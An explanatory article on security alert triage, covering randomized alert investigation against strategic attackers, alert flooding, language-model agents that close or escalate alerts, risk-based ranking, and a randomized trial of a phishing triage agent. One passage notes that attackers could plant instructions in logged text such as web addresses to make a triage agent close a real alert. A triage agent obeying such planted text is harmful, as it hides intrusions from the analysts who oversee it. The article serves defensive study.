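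Both papers tested misrouting only in experiments, with trained networks or simulated experts in place of human reviewers. They mention overloaded experts as a possible harm, but they measured accuracy and did not simulate a queue of cases for the experts.

### Why a fixed order of alerts invites attack

Many teams work through their alerts in order of priority. An attacker who knows the order and the team's capacity is safest choosing an attack whose alerts the team will never reach.

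Suppose a team receives two alerts a day and has time to examine one. Alert A may come from an attack that would cost 10,000, and alert B from one that would cost 6,000. Examining an alert always stops the attack behind it, and the attacker can launch one attack a day. If the team always examines A, the attacker always chooses B and the team loses 6,000 a day. If it always examines B, it loses 10,000 a day.

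If the team chooses at random each day, examining A with probability q, the first attack causes an average loss of 10,000 × (1 − q) and the second 6,000 × q. These are equal at q = 62.5%, where either attack causes an average loss of 3,750. Randomizing cuts the loss by more than a third without adding to the team's work.

The gain is smaller if the analyst makes mistakes. With a 30% miss rate, it is best to examine A about 73% of the time, which gives an average loss of 4,875. The daily choice also has to stay secret, although knowing the probabilities alone doesn't help the attacker. An attacker who could see the choice in advance would always pick the other attack and cause an average loss of 7,500 under the original random rule, more than with the better fixed order.

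*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to thousands of alerts over many periods. Each type of alert takes a certain amount of time to investigate, and the defender has a fixed budget per period. Each attack uses part of the attacker's own budget. The attacker sees how many alerts are waiting and knows the defender's probabilities, but not which alerts the defender will pick next. An attack succeeds if the defender examines none of the alerts it triggered, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

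The best response to a given policy is the plan that gains the attacker the most against it. There are far too many possible policies to list, so Tong and colleagues build up a small set for each side:

1. Start with a few simple policies for the defender and the attacker.
2. Calculate the best random mixture of each side's current policies, assuming that the other side also mixes as well as it can.
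3. Train a neural network to find an approximate best response to each mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the sets and repeat until neither side gains much.

In the experiments, this took fewer than 15 rounds. The result is a mixed strategy, a set of policies with a probability for each. The defender's policies also account for how many alerts of each type are waiting.

### Tests on intrusion and fraud alerts

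For the first test, Tong and colleagues ran Suricata, a widely used intrusion detector, on recorded network traffic that contained known attacks. The recording covered only ten desktop computers, so they multiplied the false alerts by 100 to imitate a larger network. This gave about 92,000 false alerts per half hour. In most tests, the defender could investigate 500 to 1,500 of them.

The new method did about 50% better than spreading the budget evenly over the alert types, which did much better than following Suricata's built-in priorities. The priorities probably failed because about 48,000 of the false alerts belonged to the highest-priority types, so a budget of 1,000 never reached the other types. Four of the seven attacks triggered only alerts of those other types.

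Some attacks also take more checks to find than others. The password-guessing attack triggered 1,230 alerts of a type that had about 7,200 false ones. Examining 20 random alerts of that type would miss the attack only about 4% of the time. An attack on a website triggered just 6 alerts of a type that had about 1,600 false ones, and 20 random checks would miss it about 93% of the time. A policy that uses these counts can assign a few checks to the first type and more to the second.

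The second test used credit card transactions, with three types of fraud and about 96 false alerts per half hour. The new method typically did at least 25% better than the alternatives, including two earlier game-theoretic methods. The two earlier methods sometimes did worse than spreading the budget evenly, because they optimized for one period at a time while the attacker planned ahead.

RIO, one of the earlier methods, did 8% to 13% better than the new method against a greedy attacker, who chose the most damaging attacks the budget allowed. But a more careful attacker could make RIO's results nearly 18% worse, so the choice of method depends partly on how sophisticated a bank expects its attackers to be. Misjudging the attacker's budget mattered less. It worsened the new method's results by about 5% in the intrusion test and under 10% in the fraud test.

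These gains are probably larger than a real team could expect. At ten minutes per alert, 1,000 investigations per half hour would occupy more than 330 analysts. The simulated investigators also recognize every attack from any one of its alerts, but real analysts would often miss an attack that triggers a single alert, even after investigating it. The method also requires knowing how many false alerts to expect and which alerts each attack sets off, so it might not account for a new kind of attack.

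### Filling the queue

The model in these tests draws false alerts from a fixed distribution, but an attacker can create extra ones. This can be easy, as with CCAT, the digit classifier that rejected almost anything after a tiny change. The attack by Galil and El-Yaniv also lowered confidence in correct answers, which would send harmless cases to review.

Alert flooding is older than these experiments. In 2001, a program called Stick could send intrusion detectors harmless network packets that matched their attack rules, producing huge numbers of false alarms. Snort, one of the detectors affected, gained an option to ignore packets that did not belong to an established connection, which made this kind of flooding harder. Stick shows that flooding was feasible, but not how often intruders used it to hide a real attack.

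Attackers have used repeated requests to put similar pressure on ordinary users who approve logins, rather than on security analysts. In 2022, according to Uber, an intruder who had a contractor's password kept trying to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor eventually accepted one.

The effect of flooding analysts with cases depends on how the system handles those that nobody reviews in time. In Brazil's instant payment system, a held transfer goes through when its time limit expires, so a thief could benefit by keeping the analysts busy. If the bank blocked expired transfers instead, the flood would stop customers from paying their bills. A bank can limit both harms by using the detector's score and the transfer amount to decide whether to release or block an expired transfer.

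Grouping related alerts can make a flood of decoys much less effective. Suppose a team can review 500 alerts a day and normally receives 400. If an attacker adds 4,600 decoys, a team that picks at random from the 5,000 alerts has only a 10% chance of examining a real attack. But if the decoys come from 20 sources and the team reviews at most five alerts from each source, the decoys take up only 100 reviews. The team can still examine the other 400 alerts, as long as none of their sources exceeds the limit.

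The attacker could hide the real attack among the decoys from one source, with only a 2% chance of it being among the five alerts the team reviews. But an analyst who finds five decoys from the same source has good reason to block that source entirely. To avoid that, the attacker would need many more sources, each triggering only a few alerts, which makes the flood harder to carry out.

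## Language-model agents that close or escalate security alerts

Many organizations send their alerts to a security operations centre, a team that watches computers and networks for attacks, often around the clock. A central system collects logs and alerts from firewalls, mail servers, laptops and other sources for analysts to search. Ndichu and colleagues describe the usual division of work, in which tier 1 analysts do the triage, reviewing each alert first and either closing it or escalating it to tier 2 for investigation. Tier 3 searches for hidden intruders and examines compromised machines.

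Tier 1 may be the last to look at an alert it closes, so closing one by mistake can leave an intruder undetected. A needless escalation takes time from more senior analysts. Companies and researchers are now trying to hand tier 1 work to language-model agents. The model chooses what to search for in the logs, reads the results and decides whether to close or escalate the alert.

### Correct alerts with harmless causes

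Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21, from seven centres. One interviewee put the share of false positives at 99% and added, "but we still have to look at them". Asked what counts as a false positive, the interviewees said that sometimes an alarm goes off although nothing relevant to security has happened. Much more often, they said, the alarm is a "benign trigger", in which a rule matches exactly the pattern it was written to match but the activity has a legitimate reason.

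Rules that look for vulnerable versions of Java, for example, fire constantly because many companies knowingly run old versions. The centre that reported this also had a customer who sold drop tables, apparently a kind of folding side table. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a database command that deletes data. The centre couldn't switch the rule off without missing real attacks of that kind.

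Recognizing a benign trigger takes knowledge of the organization, which the alert rarely contains. One team investigated a surge of unusual network traffic before learning that it came from a new security tool someone had installed without telling them. An agent that can search only the logs would face the same problem.

Measurements support what the interviewees said. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analyzed 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Benign triggers made up 49%, and at least 27% came from failed attacks. Only about 0.01% had any link to a successful attack, the one in 10,000 quoted in the first section.

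That centre receives between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day and has nine staff. Even at 30 seconds per alert, 24,000 alerts would take 25 people a full eight-hour day. Since 2020, a router has automatically blocked the addresses behind some of the alerts. Even perfect triage would have missed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period, because they could not have been detected from the network alerts. The centre's network is unusually open to outside researchers, so other organizations may see a different mix of alerts.

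In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 12 of the 20 respondents found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming, and four disagreed. Staff can also fail to act on a correct alarm. In 2013, new software at the retailer Target detected the malware that was stealing customers' card data. Target's security centre in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the one in Minneapolis, which took no action. The software could have deleted the malware itself, but Target's staff had turned that feature off. Most security centres avoid automatic responses because a false positive could interrupt the business.

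Analysts also make mistakes on the alerts they review. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 analysts at a European centre six cases built from real alarms raised there. The analysts made the right decision 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Analysts with more expertise or self-confidence did not give better explanations. The study was small and deliberately varied the difficulty of its cases, so the 83% does not measure everyday accuracy. The results suggest that analysts make some correct decisions for the wrong reasons, and the same reasoning may fail on a similar alert with a different cause.

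### Five agents with access to the logs

In most tests of automated triage, the system receives an alert together with selected evidence, but a tier 1 analyst starts with only the alert and has to find the evidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH to test agents on this task. It replays four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network through Wazuh, a widely used open-source log system. The agent receives one alert and can look up related alerts, search for a user or address, count events over time, and look for spikes or rare combinations. It then closes or escalates the alert and gives a reason. The correct answer stays hidden until scoring.

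The main test used 1,247 alerts. An attack caused 225 of them, mostly by scanning a web server for hidden directories and for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. The other 1,022 came from ordinary activity such as successful logins to the mail server, encrypted connections and antivirus updates.

Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organizing an agent, using the same model and search tools for each. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

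| Design | Procedure | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated | Share of all alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 | 10.8% |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 116 (51.6%) | 15 | 9.9% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 | 8.5% |
| Self-Refine | Criticizes its first verdict and may revise it | 115 (51.1%) | 65 | 14.0% |
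| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then may revise | 158 (70.2%) | 69 | 10.9% |

The simplest design missed the fewest attacks. It also processed the fewest tokens (words or fragments of words), about 5,000 per alert, compared with 28,000 for Self-Consistency and 33,000 for Chain-of-Verification.

The model was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Current models are far more capable, so these miss rates are a poor guide to how an agent built today would perform. The records of how each agent went wrong are more useful because they show the errors a triage system has to guard against.

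The five designs often missed different attacks, so a centre could catch more of them by escalating every alert that at least one design flagged. This would have escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%), but also 143 harmless alerts (14% of the harmless ones).

### Why the agents closed real attacks

The first problem was that the agents usually closed attack alerts when their searches found no records. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no related records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Four of the five designs closed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding no records, and the fifth, Direct-Prompt, closed 80%.

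An empty result may mean only that the agent searched the wrong hour or looked for the wrong name. Closing the alert is still usually correct, because most alerts are harmless. Investigations that found no records led to 937 correct closures and 211 missed attacks. Searching longer often led to worse decisions. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when no search came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results.

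These are correlations, and some attacks may leave few traces, which would make them hard to search for and recognize. The 211 misses are also only about a third of the five designs' total of 602. In the rest, the agent had found some records and still closed the alert.

Reviewing their own verdicts did not help the agents. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly turned closures into escalations, which raised its false escalations from 8 to 65. About half of Chain-of-Verification's changes turned escalations into closures, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had found no new records since its first verdict and was only reinterpreting the ones it had.

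Each design also made roughly as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. Closing is riskier because a wrong closure can end an investigation for good, while an analyst can still correct a wrong escalation. In four of the five designs, fewer searches returned anything before a closure than before an escalation. ReAct averaged 0.92 productive searches before closing and 1.24 before escalating.

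### AIDA's four roles

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to avoid these errors. It divides an investigation among four components, which share a log of evidence that they can add to but not rewrite:

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches. It then has to propose a verdict and cite the records that support it.
2. The Executor runs the searches. It is ordinary software without a language model, and it notes whether each search found records, found nothing or failed to run.
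3. The Adversary compares the proposed verdict with the records, without access to the Strategist's reasoning. It can point to evidence against the verdict or name evidence that is missing.
4. The Judge weighs the proposal and the challenge against the records. It closes the alert, escalates it or asks for another round of searches, with a limit of three rounds.

To escalate an alert, the Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity. To close one, it needs either a positive sign that the activity is harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify stopping, and a search that finds nothing is not enough by itself.

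In one case, an employee's account logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes from the same internal address. The Strategist proposed, with 95% confidence, that this was an attack, because the logins seemed too close together for a person to have made them. The Adversary pointed out that no login had failed or come from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

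AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) when tested with the same model and alerts as the five earlier designs. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the earlier designs, and most of the additional escalations were attacks that those designs had closed. AIDA made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. An investigation took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 US cents, so 24,000 alerts a day would cost roughly $2,600.

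The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had proposed to escalate. It never escalated an attack that the Strategist had proposed to close. It also never requested a second round of searches when all the components ran on GPT-4.1.

A smaller test on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them from the attack, removed some of the roles.

| Roles using a language model | Attack alerts caught | Harmless alerts escalated | Tokens per alert |
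|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone caught 93% of these attacks, compared with 60% for the best of the five earlier designs in the full test. It used the same model and searches, so its instructions probably account for much of the improvement. The instructions include warnings that an alert with no related activity is not necessarily harmless, and that the alert itself may be the only trace of a scan. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. They don't report testing the earlier designs with similar instructions, which would show how much the division into roles adds.

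AIDA's performance also depends heavily on the model it uses. It did as well on the 300 alerts with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, as with GPT-4.1, but it caught fewer than one attack in ten with the similarly small Llama 3.1 8B.

Dividing the work also helped in an earlier system, which Wei, Tay and colleagues tested on investigations from real security operations centres (*CORTEX*, 2025). One agent decides which kinds of check an alert needs, others carry out the checks, and a final agent writes the report. The system escalates the alert if any of the checking agents recommends it. Its false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools, but it took 3.4 times as long. These rates can't be compared with AIDA's, because Wei and colleagues compute them only on alerts that the system classified as not needing action.

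Attackers can write some of the text that these agents read, such as the web addresses in the requests that attackers send to a server. They could include instructions intended to make the agent close the alert. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but neither study tested it.

### The same error rates when attacks are rare

In ALERT-BENCH, 18% of alerts come from attacks. AIDA escalated about 230 alerts to an analyst, and 218 of them (95%) came from attacks. The other 12 or so were among the 1,022 harmless alerts.

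Suppose a centre has 10,000 alerts and only 10 come from attacks. With the same error rates, AIDA would escalate nine or ten of those 10 and about 117 harmless alerts, so only about one in 13 escalated alerts would come from an attack.

The Judge matters more in this setting. Without its 31 corrections, AIDA would have escalated 43 harmless alerts in the test, or about 420 in every 10,000.

Even with many false escalations, agents could greatly reduce analysts' work. On a day with 24,000 alerts, the Illinois centre would receive about 280 false escalations. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about six analysts a full day, which the centre's staff of nine might manage. At the same rate, a day with 134,000 alerts would require more than 30 analysts.

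AIDA's extra escalations would still be worth their cost under the figures in the first section. With 10 attack alerts in 10,000, Direct-Prompt would escalate six of them and about ten harmless alerts. AIDA would escalate nearly four more attack alerts and about 107 more harmless ones, which would cost roughly 2,100 to review. If each attack alert came from a separate attack costing 10,000, an analyst who missed 30% of the extra attack alerts would still prevent losses of about 26,000.

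All of this assumes that AIDA's error rates carry over to other networks. Tsegai and colleagues tested it on a second simulated scenario with 337 alerts, 20 of them from attacks that included password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 and escalated two harmless alerts. The alert it missed was about a web address that appeared only once in a long scan. The Strategist searched for that exact address, so it found only the original alert and not the rest of the scan. The test had too few alerts to establish whether the false escalation rate is closer to 0.1% or 2%, which is 10 or 200 false escalations per 10,000 alerts.

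### Two rules behind almost every attack alert

Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the main test. Both respond to the errors a web server returns when it can't process a visitor's requests, and neither produced any of the harmless alerts in the sample. Escalating every alert from these two rules and closing the rest would therefore have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false escalations, which is better than AIDA did on both measures.

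Nobody could have relied on that instruction beforehand, because broken links and faulty programs also cause such errors on real websites. The test also mostly measures whether an agent recognizes web scanning. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 web-scanning alerts but only one of the other five, which came from a scan for network services and an attempt to gain administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a detection rate, but gaining administrator rights is much more serious than scanning a website.

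The alerts also belong to one campaign, so an analyst who saw a few of the scanning alerts could probably find the others. An agent that misses 40% of alerts therefore does not necessarily let 40% of attacks succeed. Escalating at least one alert from each stage of an attack, early enough for someone to stop it, matters more than the share of alerts missed.

### Ranking alerts and learning from analysts

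A centre can have software rank alerts instead of closing them. Analysts start at the top, and low-ranked alerts remain available if someone has time for them. The ranking can use analysts' past decisions, patterns in the alerts, or both.

In 2025, Jalalvand and colleagues proposed L2DHF, a form of learning to defer that uses analysts' feedback. The system trains a second model on analysts' responses to predict which decisions they would prefer, and adjusts its choices to score well with that model. It also stores alerts that analysts have confirmed and uses them for regular updates.

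A survey by Ndichu and colleagues reports that a system that learns from analysts' feedback achieved gains in "AP accuracy" of 13% to 16% on one public dataset and 60% to 67% on another, with 37% fewer alerts handed to analysts. The survey places these results in its weakest category of evidence. The feedback was simulated, "AP accuracy" is not a standard measure, and the paper on the system doesn't state what it was compared with. Real feedback would also contain errors. If analysts are wrong about one alert in six, as in the study by Moosmann and colleagues, the system could learn to repeat their mistakes.

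Risk-based alerting needs no training. Each alert adds to a risk score for the user or machine involved, and an analyst gets a case only when the score passes a threshold. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a large upload might each be too common to investigate, but all three on one computer within a day may mean that malware is stealing files. Companies using the method have reported large improvements, including an 80% drop in alerts, but these reports don't come from controlled tests.

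Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, carried out the first systematic evaluation, on eight sets of alerts from five environments. They used the method to rank individual alerts and tested five signs of an attack:

- many alerts on one machine within a short time
- many different kinds of alert on one machine
- a high severity rating from the author of the rule
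- a kind of alert that is normally rare
- alerts that do not recur at regular intervals

They measured how often a randomly chosen true alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one, which would be 50% for a random order. Ranking by severity alone reached 72% on average. The best single sign, different kinds of alert within an hour, reached 87%, and a weighted combination of all five signs reached 92%. To keep the test fair, they set the weights for each dataset using only the other seven. Rarity and irregular timing each did no better than chance alone.

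In one dataset, 44 of 9,186 alerts came from an attack. Analysts who reviewed the top tenth of the combined ranking would see 43 of the 44, compared with about 29 if they reviewed the same number of alerts in order of severity. Even with the combined ranking, they would read about 20 false alerts for each true one.

That dataset and one other come from the same simulated attack as ALERT-BENCH's main test. In the other, which contains alerts from the computers themselves, severity alone ranked true alerts above false ones 99% of the time. Counting the alerts on a machine within a minute did so almost perfectly, since a web scan sets off hundreds of alerts in a burst. The five agent designs missed at least 40% of attack alerts in a scenario where simple counting separates most of them from false alerts. Uetz and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a method requiring more computation should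 first show that it beats risk-based alerting, a comparison ALERT-BENCH did not include. Risk-based alerting requires considerably less computation than the agents, since one processor core can score 134,000 alerts in under six minutes.

The best version of the method looks at alerts both before and after the one it scores, which means waiting about half an hour. A version that used only earlier alerts scored 75%, barely better than severity. An attacker who knows the time window can spread an attack's steps over a longer period, although a single step often sets off several rules at once. Only one of the eight datasets includes the normal activity of a real company, and nobody has yet measured whether the ranking makes analysts less tired.

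### Ranking incidents for thousands of organizations

*Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that ranks incidents, which are groups of related alerts, for tens of thousands of organizations. The system tries to put the most urgent incidents first. It does not estimate whether an incident is a real attack, because a real but minor incident may be less urgent than several others.

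It adapts a formula that search engines use to rank documents. Each incident has a list of features, such as the detector that fired, the attack technique and whether an important machine is involved. The score is the sum of rarity × frequency over all features. If n of N past incidents have a feature, its rarity is log((N + 1)/(n + 1)). Among a million incidents, a feature that occurs in 100 therefore counts about twice as much as one that occurs in 10,000.

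A feature's frequency value rises more slowly as the feature repeats. In an incident of average size, a feature that appears f times has a frequency value of 3f/(f + 2). The value is 1 for one appearance, 1.5 for two and 2.5 for ten, and it never reaches 3. A noisy detector therefore can't push an incident to the top just by firing hundreds of times. Security researchers can also multiply a feature's rarity by a factor between 0.1 and 2, mostly to reduce the weight of features that are rare but unimportant.

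To test the ranking, experts reviewed the full queues of 1,000 organizations and chose the incidents to handle first, without seeing the system's scores. On average, 92.8% of the system's top ten matched the experts' choices. Sorting by severity matched 52.1%, and showing the newest incidents first matched 13.7%. The search formula without Microsoft's additions matched 78.6%, and most of the remaining gain came from the researchers' adjustments. Since security experts supplied both the adjustments and the reference rankings, some of the agreement may reflect shared opinions about what is urgent.

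Freitas and colleagues also found that analysts opened the details of alerts in the system's top ten incidents 5.8% more often than in the top ten by severity. Analysts kept the system's order in 97.4% of sessions, but that order was the default. It also placed its top incidents at the top of the screen, where people are more likely to click. Showing some organizations the severity order for a few weeks would help to separate the effect of position from that of the ranking, especially if Microsoft also recorded how quickly each group stopped real attacks.

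## A randomised trial of phishing triage with an AI agent

Many companies give employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. Someone then has to review the reported emails, most of which turn out to be harmless. Microsoft sells an AI agent for this work. According to Microsoft, the agent examines each reported email, closes the ones it classifies as false alarms and leaves the rest open for an analyst. If it classifies an attack as harmless, no analyst will normally see the email.

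In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) measured how the agent affects analysts' speed and accuracy. Bono works for Microsoft, which put the agent on general release the following month.

### Three groups of analysts

The trial assigned 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft to three groups at random:

- The control group (52 analysts) got their emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
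- The aware group (56) got the emails that the agent judged malicious first. They saw its verdict on every email and a short explanation.
- The blind group (59) got their emails in the same order as the aware group, but saw no verdicts and didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

Each analyst judged 25 emails from a pool of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts had classified 11 of the 93 as malicious. For each email, the analyst could open a folder of screenshots, links and attachments. The analyst then had to answer "malicious" or "not malicious" and could not go back. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, with four points for recognizing a malicious email and one for recognizing a harmless one.

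The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono created mistakes by reversing some verdicts and replacing their explanations. The false explanation for a malicious email imitating Microsoft 365, for example, came from a genuine Microsoft 365 email. In every queue, one attack was labelled harmless and one harmless email was labelled malicious. The other 23 verdicts, on four attacks and 19 harmless emails, were correct.

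This gave the agent 80% precision and 80% recall, which Bono describes as close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. The aware group learned in advance that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "harmless" ones were correct.

### Finding attacks faster

The main measure was the number of malicious emails that analysts correctly identified per minute. Bono calculated it as if every email that the agent judged harmless had been closed without an analyst reading it. The analysts actually read all 25 emails, so the calculation combines their answers on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the others.

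The table compares the aware group under this policy with the control group. The last column comes from applying the same policy to the blind group.

| Malicious share of emails | Agent's precision and recall | Attacks found per minute, relative to control | Share of the gain from closing emails unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 100% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 11.8% | 80% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times | 87% |
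| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times | 83% |

Most of the gain comes from reading fewer emails. When 11.8% of emails are malicious, an analyst without the agent reads about eight and a half emails for every attack, while one with a perfect agent reads only the attacks. The verdicts and explanations account for the remaining 13% to 22% of the gain.

When the aware group read the whole queue, the agent saved little time. They took 50.5 minutes on average, compared with 56.9 for the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they spent 53% longer on each malicious email.

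The 6.5-fold increase was in how fast analysts found attacks, not in how many they found. The control group found 79% of the attacks, so no method could have found even 1.3 times as many. Pinkston (2025), in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, left out "per analyst minute" when announcing the product's release, and claimed that it "identified 6.5X more malicious alerts".

### Did the policy miss more attacks?

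With a perfect agent, the policy raised recall from 79% to 88% and precision from 42% to 100%. The 100% precision follows from the setup, since analysts who receive only malicious emails can't raise a false alarm.

With the imperfect agent, precision was 88% but recall was only 70%, because either the agent or the analysts could miss an attack. The agent flagged 80% of attacks and the analysts confirmed 88% of those, or 70% of all attacks. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimates that recall was 4 percentage points lower than in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

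Bono takes this to mean that the extra speed does not reduce protection, but the trial was too small to establish that. One stated aim was to test whether recall would stay within about 3 points of the manual level. The reported p-value of 0.497 implies a 95% confidence interval for the change in recall that runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 8.

### Accepting a wrong "harmless" verdict

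The trial's best evidence on automation bias is how the aware group judged the emails that the agent got wrong. The table shows how many analysts misjudged each kind of email. The control group saw the same kinds of email without the agent's verdicts.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Control group wrong | Aware group wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Correct | 18% | 12% |
| Malicious | Wrong | 17% | 46% |
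| Harmless | Correct | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless | Wrong | 48% | 54% |

A false "harmless" verdict from the agent raised the share of analysts who missed the attack by 29 percentage points, while a false "malicious" verdict raised the share who flagged a harmless email by only 6 points. Bono concludes that analysts do not automatically accept "malicious" verdicts but are less careful with emails the agent has judged harmless.

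The effect on missed attacks is clear, but how much it differs from the effect on false alarms is less certain. Each analyst saw only one mistake of each kind, so the percentages correspond to 26 of 56 analysts against 9 of 52 for the missed attacks, and 30 of 56 against 25 of 52 for the false alarms. With so few answers, the true effect of a false "malicious" verdict could be as large as 24 percentage points.

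The order of the emails may also explain part of the 29 points. In the aware group, the attack with the false verdict always came among the last 20 emails, after all the other attacks, while in the control group it could come anywhere. The blind group saw the emails in the same order but without the verdicts, so its miss rate would separate the effect of the order from that of the false verdict. However, Bono reports error rates by kind of email only for the other two groups.

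Accepting the agent's "harmless" verdict could also be reasonable. An email that the agent judged harmless had a 5% chance of being malicious. The control group called 83% of the attacks the agent missed malicious, but also 35% of ordinary harmless emails, so an analyst's own suspicion would raise the chance only to about 11%. Under the trial's points system, "malicious" is the better answer only when the chance is above 20%. With the heavier penalty for missed attacks in the first section, the threshold is about 2%, and the analyst should act on the suspicion. A company that rewards its analysts as the trial did could be encouraging them to defer to the agent.

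Doctors have shown a larger effect. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust later ones.

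People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Answering first may partly explain this, since *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they must decide before seeing it.

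### Is it worth reading the emails the agent would close?

The aware group caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had supposedly missed. This counts against Bono's argument that analysts will probably agree with the agent when it judges an email harmless, and so should not see those emails. Reading the whole queue would have given the group a recall of about 81%, compared with 70% under Bono's policy.

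The stronger argument for the policy is the time this takes. The aware group averaged 2.8 minutes on a malicious email and 1.8 on a harmless one. Bono's table labels these figures as seconds, but they must be minutes. Five malicious emails and 20 harmless ones add up to 50, which matches the 50.5 given for the full set, and nobody could examine 25 emails and their attachments in 50 seconds. Reading the 20 emails that the agent judged harmless took about 37 minutes and caught about half an attack on average, or one for every 69 minutes of work.

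Whether that is too long depends mainly on how many attacks the agent misses. The next table applies the trial's times and error rates to 1,000 reported emails, of which 11.8% are malicious. It assumes that 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts are correct. The costs come from the first section and are averaged over the emails the agent judges harmless. "Verdict hidden" uses the control group's error rates.

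| Agent's recall | Attacks it judges harmless | Hours of reading per attack found, verdict shown | Cost: close unread | Cost: review, verdict shown | Cost: review, verdict hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 2 | 268 | 171 | 134 |
| 95% | 6 | 8 | 69 | 79 | 101 |
| 99% | 1 | 40 | 14 | 54 | 92 |

Closing emails unread becomes the cheapest of the three options once the agent's recall passes about 94%. At 80% recall, which Bono calls close to Microsoft's own measurements, it is the most expensive. A team that puts a lower cost on missed attacks, or has no analysts to spare, could still reasonably choose it, since analysts working without the agent also missed about a fifth of attacks.

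The trial tested only email, so the answer could also be different for other alerts. Microsoft is previewing a version of the agent that handles cloud and identity alerts, such as signs that someone is guessing passwords. Tsegai and colleagues found that recall varies widely between agents.

### Hiding the verdict and checking a sample

At 80% recall, having analysts review the emails without seeing the agent's verdict is the cheapest choice in the table. Judging by the control group, they would catch 83% of the attacks the agent missed, compared with 54% when they see the verdict. They would also wrongly flag 35% of the harmless emails instead of 14%, so hiding the verdict becomes a poor choice when the agent rarely misses an attack.

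To hide the agent's verdict from analysts, the team would have to remove the label from the screen and also mix the emails the agent has closed into the ordinary queue. If analysts received these emails separately, they could guess the verdict.

The 83% may also be too optimistic, because a fifth of the control group's emails were malicious. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes how people searching images miss far more targets when targets are rare. Researchers have found this effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners and have struggled to reduce it. If an agent had 95% recall, fewer than one in a hundred of the emails it closed would be attacks.

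An intermediate option is to show analysts the evidence the agent has collected but not its conclusion. In experiments on fact-checking, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that this was the only form of assistance that helped people when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing a model's two most likely answers helped people when the model was right but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong. Having people answer smaller parts of a question, without seeing the model's answers, did not produce this imbalance. Neither study used security analysts.

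A team without time to review every closed email can check a random sample. Suppose it receives 1,000 reports a week and its analysts spend about four hours judging 100 of the closed emails without seeing the agent's verdict. If the agent's recall is 80%, they will find only about two of the 24 attacks it misses each week, but the sample also shows how often the agent closes an email it shouldn't. After four weeks, the analysts would have found about nine missed attacks if recall were 80%, two if it were 95%, and probably none if it were 99%.

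An analyst with the control group's error rate would also wrongly flag about 34 emails in each week's sample. A second analyst would need to check every flagged email, or the agent would appear to miss far more attacks than it does.

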